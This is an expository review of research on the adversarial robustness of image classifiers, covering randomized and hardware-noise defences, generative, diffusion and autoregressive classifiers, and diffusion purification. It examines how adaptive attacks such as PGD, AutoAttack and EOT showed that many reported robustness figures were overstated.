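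Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested sampled labels, dropout, Gaussian noise and random cropping on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the same network without randomness, whatever the kind or strength of the noise. In a smaller test with sampled labels, they were also about as small as those from white-box attacks with access to the true gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such defences add almost no robustness against attackers who see only labels.

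They measured the distance to the point where the true class and a wrong class are equally likely. A single query at that point returns the wrong label only about half the time, so an attacker who needs to succeed reliably must go somewhat further. They also reported robust accuracy, but considered it a poor way to compare different kinds or levels of noise, because noise changes accuracy even without an attack.

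The main obstacle is the number of queries, since the attack may need a million per image at high noise levels. That took about a minute for MNIST on the researchers' own graphics card, but an online service could easily notice the queries or charge for them.

### A network of oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes a random classifier called oscillatory predictive learning. Each of its units behaves like a rotating arrow that turns towards a direction set by its neighbours and the image. The arrows start in random directions at every prediction. Before learning any labels, the network is trained on two altered views of the same image to predict its internal representation of one view from its representation of the other.

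Its CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| AutoAttack for random classifiers, 20 draws per gradient | 76.63 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per gradient | 76.10 |
| PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

The researchers interpret the Square Attack result as a good sign, because gradient attacks did more damage than this attack, which uses no gradients. But in the last row, adversarial images made on an unrelated network, without any knowledge of the oscillators' weights, did six points more damage than AutoAttack with full access, which is one sign of masked gradients. The researchers acknowledge this, decline to treat the AutoAttack figure as the worst case, and warn that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

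The headline figure of 76.63% is higher than the 73.71% and 75.28% that the paper cites for two adversarially trained models under the standard AutoAttack, but 70.59% is lower than both. Even 70.59% may be too high, because it counts as failures only the images broken by the transferred perturbations, and AutoAttack may have broken some of the others.

Randomness does not seem to be the main source of this robustness. The network also started from random positions when its arrows had four dimensions instead of two. It reached 92% accuracy on clean images but only 0.03% under AutoAttack, so the random starts evidently did not protect it. In one comparison, turning the randomness off improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Running the full AutoAttack on a version with fixed starting positions would be a better test, because fixed positions would remove the noise from the gradients.

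### Stochastic resonance without random draws

In electronics, stochastic resonance means adding noise to a signal to detect details finer than the instrument's resolution. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. They shift the image by a few pixels in each direction, run part of the network on every shifted copy, shift the features back and average them. Shifts of up to three pixels give 7 × 7 = 49 copies.

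The tested defence is deterministic, despite its name, because it uses every shift within the limit instead of drawing some at random. An image therefore always gets the same label. The attacker doesn't need EOT, gains nothing from repeating a query, and can compute an exact gradient through all the shifted copies.

Lao and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10. The underlying network was a ResNet-18 with adversarial training, which provided most of the robustness. In per cent:

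| Attack | Network alone | With shifts, attacker unaware | With shifts, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.21 | 61.02 | 58.81 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37 | 55.17 | 52.39 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 47.38 | 55.53 | 52.73 |
| AutoAttack | 44.11 | 49.78 | not reported |

The shifts still improve accuracy under PGD by six points when the attacker knows about them, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. This gain is modest and believable. Unfortunately, the AutoAttack figure is missing, and it is the most important one because AutoAttack is the strongest test in the table. AutoAttack could have been used here, since it works on deterministic defences.

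According to Lao and colleagues, averaging N copies shrinks the effect of a perturbation by a factor of √N if the copies' responses are uncorrelated, so 49 copies would shrink it to 14% of its original size. But in a vision transformer under an adaptive attack, they measured correlations between the copies' responses that ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across layers. If all the responses are equally strong, the effect would then shrink only to between 33% and 65%. The attacker can look for perturbations that affect all the copies in the same way, much as EOT does for random draws.

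Lao and colleagues count the time and memory needed for the adaptive attack as an additional defence. The attack takes eight times as long on CIFAR-10, and it needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for a single 224 × 224 image, which they call impractical on standard hardware. Many graphics cards have more memory than that. An attacker can also save memory by running the copies one at a time to get the average, then running them again to add up their gradients. This takes longer but needs little more memory than a single copy.

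### A chip that computes with noise

Analog in-memory computing hardware is inherently noisy. It stores each weight of a network as the electrical conductance of a device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the memory does the multiplications and additions. This saves the energy of moving weights to a processor, but the stored weights are never exact.

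Lammie, Büchel and colleagues describe *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) as the first test of whether such noise protects a real chip. They used an IBM chip with phase-change memory, which uses a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. The chip has blocks of 256 × 256 cells with four devices in each cell.

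The noise comes from several sources. Programming noise is the error in writing a weight, which stays the same until someone rewrites the device. Read noise makes the conductance fluctuate from one calculation to the next, and amplifiers and other circuits add output noise to the result. Lammie and colleagues had retrained the network with artificial noise in its weights so that it would tolerate these errors. It labelled 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly on the chip, about four percentage points fewer than with ordinary arithmetic.

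They attacked five versions of the network with PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes a single pixel. The original network was the easiest to fool. Retraining with noise helped, and a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights did better still. A software model of the analog chip and the chip itself were the hardest to fool. They made the adversarial images for the chip on the software model, which gave the chip an advantage in this first comparison. The advantage was probably small, since the software model gave similar results when they attacked it directly.

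The digital accelerator is deterministic and uses the same retrained network, yet it seemed more robust than the full-precision version. Rounding weights and activations to a few bits turns a smooth function into a step function, which is a known cause of useless gradients. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore come from weaker attacks. Square Attack and OnePixel don't use gradients, but the chip's fluctuations can disrupt them, much as random scaling of the scores disrupted Square Attack.

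### Which noise protects

To separate the effects of different kinds of noise, Lammie and colleagues simulated each kind alone and adjusted its strength until it lowered clean accuracy by the same 5%. Noise added to the output protected the network more than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because only the effect of weight noise depends on the input. It made no difference whether the noise was new at each calculation or fixed from the start.

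That last result is hard to reconcile with the angle analysis, because a network with fixed noise is an ordinary deterministic network with slightly wrong weights. If the simulated attacker used the same noisy network that later labelled the images, the two decision boundaries were identical and the protection must have another cause, such as shorter gradients. If the simulation drew new noise between the attack and the test, the attacker was like someone who has one chip and attacks another.

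In the simulations, stronger noise increased robustness but also caused more errors on clean images. Lammie and colleagues expect chips of this kind to become less robust as engineers learn to suppress the noise, and suggest that future designs could keep or even add the most useful kinds of noise.

### Attacks with the chip in the loop

A white-box attacker who has the chip needs to know the weights it really uses, which differ from the weights someone meant to program. Lammie and colleagues estimated them by recording the inputs x_b and outputs y_b of a layer and looking for the weight matrix G that minimises

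‖G x_1 − y_1‖ + … + ‖G x_B − y_B‖

With enough recordings, the read noise averages out, and the estimated weights include the programming errors. The attackers then built an ordinary software network from these weights and computed gradients through it.

On the chip, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks made on the software model, but less often than attacks made and tested on the digital accelerator. The chip therefore kept some of its advantage against an attacker with full access. Lammie and colleagues plot the results as curves along which the number of attack steps and the size of the perturbation increase together. They chose the largest perturbations by checking by eye whether the true label still fitted the image. The curves show which hardware is more robust, but they don't give a robust accuracy at 8/255 to compare with the defences above.

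The attack also takes more work, because the attacker has to measure signals inside the chip and estimate the weights again as the conductances drift. The programming errors differ from chip to chip, so Lammie and colleagues argue that a perturbation made for one chip is not useful for attacking many at once. They may be too optimistic, because all chips with the same network share the intended weights, and an attacker can target the chips' average behaviour just as EOT targets the average over random draws.

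Lammie and colleagues also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is too large for the chip. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the simulated noise again made a gradient-based attack less successful. They accept that dedicated defences may work better than hardware noise, but point out that the noise adds no overhead on a chip that already has it.

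### Memristive, spintronic and thermodynamic hardware

Other chips store weights in memristive devices, whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. According to Lammie and colleagues, earlier studies of these chips' robustness relied on simulation, although one used noise measurements from three prototype chips. Several groups have designed attacks that exploit the devices' flaws, so imperfect hardware can also help an attacker.

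Spintronic Bayesian classifiers would sample a network's weights using tiny magnets that flip at random, and thermodynamic computers would draw samples using heat fluctuations in their circuits. It is unclear whether anyone has attacked classifiers on either kind of hardware. The results for phase-change memory may not apply to them, because the kind and strength of the noise affected robustness in Lammie and colleagues' simulations.

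The angle analysis applies to any chip that makes a fresh draw at each prediction. The chip's protection would depend on how many draws an attacker can make. The main advantage of such hardware is that it makes draws quickly and with few resources, which would also help an attacker who owned the chip. A convincing test would increase the number of draws per gradient until robust accuracy stopped falling, and would then try PopSkipJump, which needs no model of the hardware.

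## Attack experiments on generative classifiers

A generative classifier estimates how likely an image is under each class, and Bayes' theorem converts these likelihoods into class probabilities. Suppose two classes are equally common, and an image has a log-likelihood of −100 under the first and −103 under the second. The first class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. To flip the label, an attacker has to close a gap of only 3 between the log-likelihoods, for example by changing them to −101.5 and −101.4. This lowers the image's log-likelihood under both classes combined by less than 1, so a filter that rejects improbable images would probably miss the attack.

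The gap is also easy to differentiate. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, note that Bayes' theorem amounts to a softmax whose logits are the log joint probabilities of image and label, so existing attacks apply directly. In the simplest case, each class has an average image μ_k and the same Gaussian noise σ in every pixel. The gap between the two classes is then

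(μ₁ − μ₂) · x / σ² + constant

which is a weighted sum of the pixels. The classifier is therefore linear, and many small pixel changes can add up as in the first section. A generative model can describe both classes perfectly and still give a classifier that is easy to fool.

People expected generative classifiers to resist attacks better than ordinary classifiers because they have to model every pixel, while an ordinary classifier can ignore pixels that don't help it separate the training images. An ordinary classifier's training also does little to control how it treats images unlike those it was trained on. If attacked images lie off the data manifold, a generative model should assign them low likelihood under the wrong class, so the classifier can keep the right label or reject the image as improbable.

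### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, gave each digit its own variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the latent vector) while the other draws an image from such a list. To classify an image, their method looks for the latent vector z that lets each digit's network draw the closest match. It tries 8,000 random vectors per digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for digit c is

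−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − (a penalty for an unusual z)

where G_c(z) is the drawing. The digit with the highest score wins, and if all the scores are very poor, the formula for the final probabilities makes them nearly equal.

A perturbation can change these scores only gradually. Suppose the best drawing of the true digit is 4 away from the image and the best drawing of any other digit is 6 away. After a perturbation of length ε, the first distance is at most 4 + ε and the second is at least 6 − ε. If we ignore the penalty, the label cannot change while ε is below 1. Schott and colleagues' full formula includes the penalty and gives an average safe L2 radius of 0.69 on MNIST. This result is slightly weaker than a certificate because the search might miss a closer drawing of a wrong digit.

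They ran many attacks and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. The accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | No attack | L2 budget 1.5 | L-infinity budget 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarial training | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
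| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

Analysis by synthesis kept 80% accuracy under one budget but 8% under another, largely because the second budget is much larger. It allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, while the median successful L2 attack on this classifier had a length of only 2.3. The rounded version first sets every pixel to black or white, which erases a change of 0.3 to a pixel that was already black or white. Rounding alone gave an ordinary network 64% accuracy, so it probably accounts for much of the rounded version's 77%.

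Schott and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compute gradients through their method's search, which may have given it an unfair advantage. They estimated the gradients numerically instead. They also ran attacks that use only the predicted labels, and one that moves the image towards the model's best drawing of the most likely wrong digit.

However, an exact gradient seems possible. At the best z, a tiny change in z no longer affects the score, so an attacker can hold z fixed and differentiate the formula, which gives (G_c(z) − x)/σ². The gap between two digits' scores closes fastest in the direction from the true digit's drawing to the wrong digit's. The paper's attack moves in a similar direction, so the 80% may be close to correct, but PGD with this gradient would be a useful check.

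The method did not extend easily to photographs. A preliminary version classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any attack.

### Deep Bayes and the adaptive attack

Li and colleagues needed much less computation because they estimated each class's likelihood from ten random latent vectors instead of running a long search. They called this a deep Bayes classifier. The fully generative versions they tried on CIFAR-10 scored below 50%, so they first tested on just two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. For all ten classes, they replaced the pixels with features from VGG16, an ordinary pretrained network, and clean accuracy rose to about 90%. They also added detectors, one of which rejects an image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

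Deep Bayes generally did better than ordinary classifiers under the same attacks. But on MNIST, the stronger of two iterative attacks already reduced the accuracy of all four versions to below 8% at the usual budget of 0.3. Li and colleagues also ran attacks that did not use the exact gradient. They concluded that gradient masking was unlikely because these attacks did less damage, but they did not claim robustness to every possible attack.

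*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out a sign that the original attacks were too weak. Accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Their first successful attack tried thousands of random perturbations and brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. It worked because ten latent vectors gave very noisy scores. Even an unchanged test image had a 5% to 10% chance of a wrong label at each query, so submitting it ten times would produce at least one error 40% to 65% of the time.

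To find more reliable perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues examined the four terms in each class's score. One measures how well the latent vector reproduces the image, another how well it reproduces the label, and the other two involve the latent vector's probability. Only the label term differed much between classes, so they ran PGD on that term alone, with 100 latent vectors instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (at 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255).

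The same observation weakens the argument that deep Bayes should be robust. If the image term is nearly the same for every class, the model of the image has little influence on the label. The classifier then works much like an ordinary network that predicts the label from a latent vector.

The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues then altered each image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class. The classifier and the detector receive only the features, so both treated the altered image like the clean one, and the attack always succeeded. On MNIST, the final adversarial examples worked on 90% of queries. When they fixed the random draws, which did not affect the model's accuracy, the success rate rose to 100%.

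### Why likelihood is a weak guard

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* why a good image model may make little use of the label. Their models need about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 11,000 bits in total. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Using the label therefore barely improves the likelihood, and their model trained only to maximise likelihood reached 56.8% accuracy. Giving extra weight to classification during training raised this to 83% or 84%, but made the likelihood slightly worse.

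The imbalance also makes attacks hard to detect. For one class out of ten to have a probability of 99.999%, its log-likelihood has to exceed each of the others by about 14 (or about 6 in base-10 logarithms, the figure Fetaya and colleagues give). The log-likelihoods of normal images are in the thousands and vary by much more than 14, so the log-likelihood of an image paired with a wrong label doesn't look unusual.

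They tested this with flow models, invertible networks that give an exact likelihood, and rejected any image whose likelihood was too low. One of their attacks, the boundary attack, uses only the system's decisions. Like HopSkipJump, it starts from an image with a wrong label, here a real image of another class, and moves towards the original image. For every CIFAR-10 image, it found an undetected adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.13, less than a tenth of the maximum L2 distance when each value can change by up to 8/255. The attack never succeeded on MNIST.

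A gradient attack adapted to avoid the detector gave almost the opposite ranking. It succeeded on 14% to 17% of MNIST images and only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. Testing with this attack alone would have made the CIFAR-10 models seem very robust.

To explain the difference, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends were much less likely than real digits, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend of every pair, although it rejected 21% of the real test images. The boundary attack could therefore move from one class to another without passing through a region of low likelihood.

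A follow-up experiment put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. The amount of detail unrelated to the label therefore seems to matter more than how hard the classes are to tell apart.

A more accurate image model would not necessarily help. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with a construction that works in high dimensions. In one example, each image has 3,072 values. A thousandth of class 0 lies inside the ball of radius 1, and nearly all the rest lies in a shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01. A millionth of class 1 also lies inside the ball, and the rest lies between radius 2 and radius 3. An image inside the ball is therefore 1,000 times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1.

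Now suppose a model is exactly right about class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. Almost all of that ball's volume is in the shell, so the model is nearly right about class 0 too. But it puts only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of class 0 inside the inner ball, so it favours class 1 there by about 20 trillion to one. Nearly half of all images lie in the shell, and an attacker can push each of them into the inner ball with a perturbation of at most 0.01. The image becomes more likely under the model when it enters the inner ball, so a likelihood threshold cannot detect the attack.

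### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, one of Fetaya's co-authors, and his colleagues proposed joint energy-based models in 2020. These treat an ordinary classifier as a generative model by reading each logit as a log joint probability, up to an unknown constant:

log p(x, k) = z_k(x) − constant

The network then learns to classify images and to give real images a higher total probability than generated ones. The constant cancels in Bayes' theorem, which leaves the ordinary softmax. At test time the network is an ordinary deterministic classifier, so any robustness comes from its trained weights, and AutoAttack can test it without changes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) lists this model among the generative classifiers that improved adversarial robustness.

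### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and a version trained with labels can also classify them. The procedure first adds Gaussian noise e to the image:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e

where a sets the noise level. The network then predicts e from the noisy image once for every possible label. The correct label should help it most, so the procedure measures the squared error of each prediction, averages over many noise draws and noise levels, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This average stands in for the negative log-likelihood, which a diffusion model cannot compute directly.

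The noise often affects the error more than the label does. For example, one draw might give errors of 40.1 for "cat" and 40.4 for "dog", and the next 52.0 and 52.2. Using the same noise for every label makes the comparison much steadier, since the error for "cat" is lower by 0.3 and then by 0.2. The method still needs many draws. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes one standard procedure that uses 25 draws for every class and then 250 for each of the best five. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes 26,250 network runs per image.

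An attacker can differentiate the average error one draw at a time, because each draw passes through the network only once. This takes a lot of time but little memory. A tester who used too few draws to save time would overstate the classifier's robustness.

Li, Kumar and Pathak credit work by Huanran Chen and co-authors from 2023 and 2024 with improving adversarial robustness through diffusion classifiers. The 2024 work also provides certificates, and Chen, Inouye and Gao describe the gains in certified robustness as substantial. Certificates are plausible because, if the individual errors are bounded, averaging them over Gaussian noise limits how fast the average can change with the image, as in randomised smoothing. They are especially valuable for a classifier this slow, since an attack may fail only because the tester ran out of computing time.

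### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion purification, the defence that Liu and Wei tested, uses a diffusion model only to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Nie and co-authors proposed a version called DiffPure in 2022. The decision boundary is still that of the ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues had already made this objection to earlier defences that cleaned images with generative models.

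The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to Liu and Wei, a later evaluation put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84%, and the paper on ADBM, a rival purifier, put it at 45.83%.

The main difficulty was computing the gradient, because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a great deal of computation. The DiffPure paper instead estimated it by solving a second equation alongside the denoising process. Small errors in such an estimate can build up. If each of 100 steps were wrong by 1% in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 2.7, and errors that differ between pixels would also turn the gradient away from the best direction. The evaluation that found 46.84% used full gradients with PGD and EOT. It changed the attack as well as the gradient, so the approximation may not explain the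 whole 24-point drop.

Another shortcut is to run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged. This assumes that purification makes only small changes, but Liu and Wei found large changes on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance between attacked images and their clean originals rose from 1.1 before purification to 3.6 afterwards. Their own ImageNet tests used this shortcut, so the results may overstate robustness.

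Another team reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 16.8% by fixing the random numbers and giving them to the attacker. This attacker is more powerful, as in Liu and Wei's test with fixed random numbers, so the fall from about 46% to 16.8% should not be attributed to correcting another gradient error. The 46% is also well below the 59.3% that Liu and Wei measured with EOT, which is another reason to suspect that their EOT attack was too weak.

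Purification still gives some protection when the attacker knows the random numbers. Liu and Wei found that it shrinks the differences between nearby images, although it moves all of them away from the original. At their usual noise level, it shrank small random perturbations to 23% of their original size. With less noise, it shrank them to 55%, and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With more noise, it shrank them to 20%, and accuracy rose to 35.3%. Leaving out the first stage, which adds noise to the image, raised accuracy to 43.0%, about the same as the weakest of the ten RobustBench models in the first section.

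But an attacker does not have to use random perturbations. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that purification mainly shrinks changes that move an input off the data manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

### Autoregressive and hybrid classifiers

Chen, Inouye and Gao use an autoregressive model, which divides an image into tokens and predicts them in sequence. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image, so the classifier needs one pass per class instead of hundreds. On 100 ImageNet classes, their best version came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier and needed 89 times less computation.

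The tokens could complicate an attack experiment. When the researchers added slight noise to an image's internal features, 69% of the tokens changed, although the reconstructed image looked almost the same. Converting features to tokens also rounds them, which masks the gradient, so a fair test would compute gradients through a smooth approximation of this step. The researchers make the likelihood more stable by averaging it over several noisy copies, so the attack would need to average over them too.

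*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu et al., 2024) extends the deep Bayes approach. Its classifier takes both the image and its VGG features, and its generative model includes a separate variable for adversarial perturbations. Trained only on clean images, the classifier reached 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Under 30 steps of PGD, its accuracy was more than 80% at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1.

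These results are hard to judge because the paper describes the PGD budget of 0.05 as an L2 length. If that is right, the attack can change each value by only about 0.2/255 on average. If the budget is instead per pixel, it is about 13/255, and the classifier would have beaten all ten RobustBench models at a larger budget and without adversarial training. Confirming a result that good would require much stronger tests than FGSM and PGD. The classifier also samples random latent variables at prediction, so the attack should average over them.

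Based on their tests, Zhao and colleagues also rated deep Bayes classifiers with VGG features as fairly robust, four years after Tramèr and colleagues had broken a classifier of that type. Matching another image's VGG features would not be enough to fool the new classifier, because it also uses the pixels. However, an attacker could try to match its latent variables.

They attribute the robustness to better interpretability. But two of their interpretability measures are the size of the perturbation an attack needs and the number of steps it takes, so a correlation with robustness is almost guaranteed. Their other measure is the drop in accuracy after removing the pixels that seem most important and retraining. By this measure, one of the deep Bayes classifiers was less interpretable than plain VGG16 (0.43 compared with 0.48), although it was more robust in their tests.

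### Misleading features in ordinary data

Some recent papers use "robustness" for a different property. Li, Kumar and Pathak study classifiers that rely on features that usually accompany the right label but don't determine it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, very few men are blond, so a network meant to recognise blond hair tends to use the person's sex as a clue. The researchers measured accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst, such as blond men, or on data from a new source.

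| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 53.3 | 61.4 |

They attribute the improvement to the generative model having to model the whole input. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut works for most training examples, while a generative model has to learn the other features too. Chen, Inouye and Gao did not find the same level of robustness to changed data in their autoregressive classifier, so the advantage may depend on the kind of generative model.

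None of the inputs in these tests comes from an attacker. A photograph of a blond man is rare in CelebA but otherwise ordinary, whereas an adversarial perturbation is the worst change someone can find for a particular network. A classifier could classify every blond man correctly and still fail under PGD at 8/255. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to changes in ordinary data.
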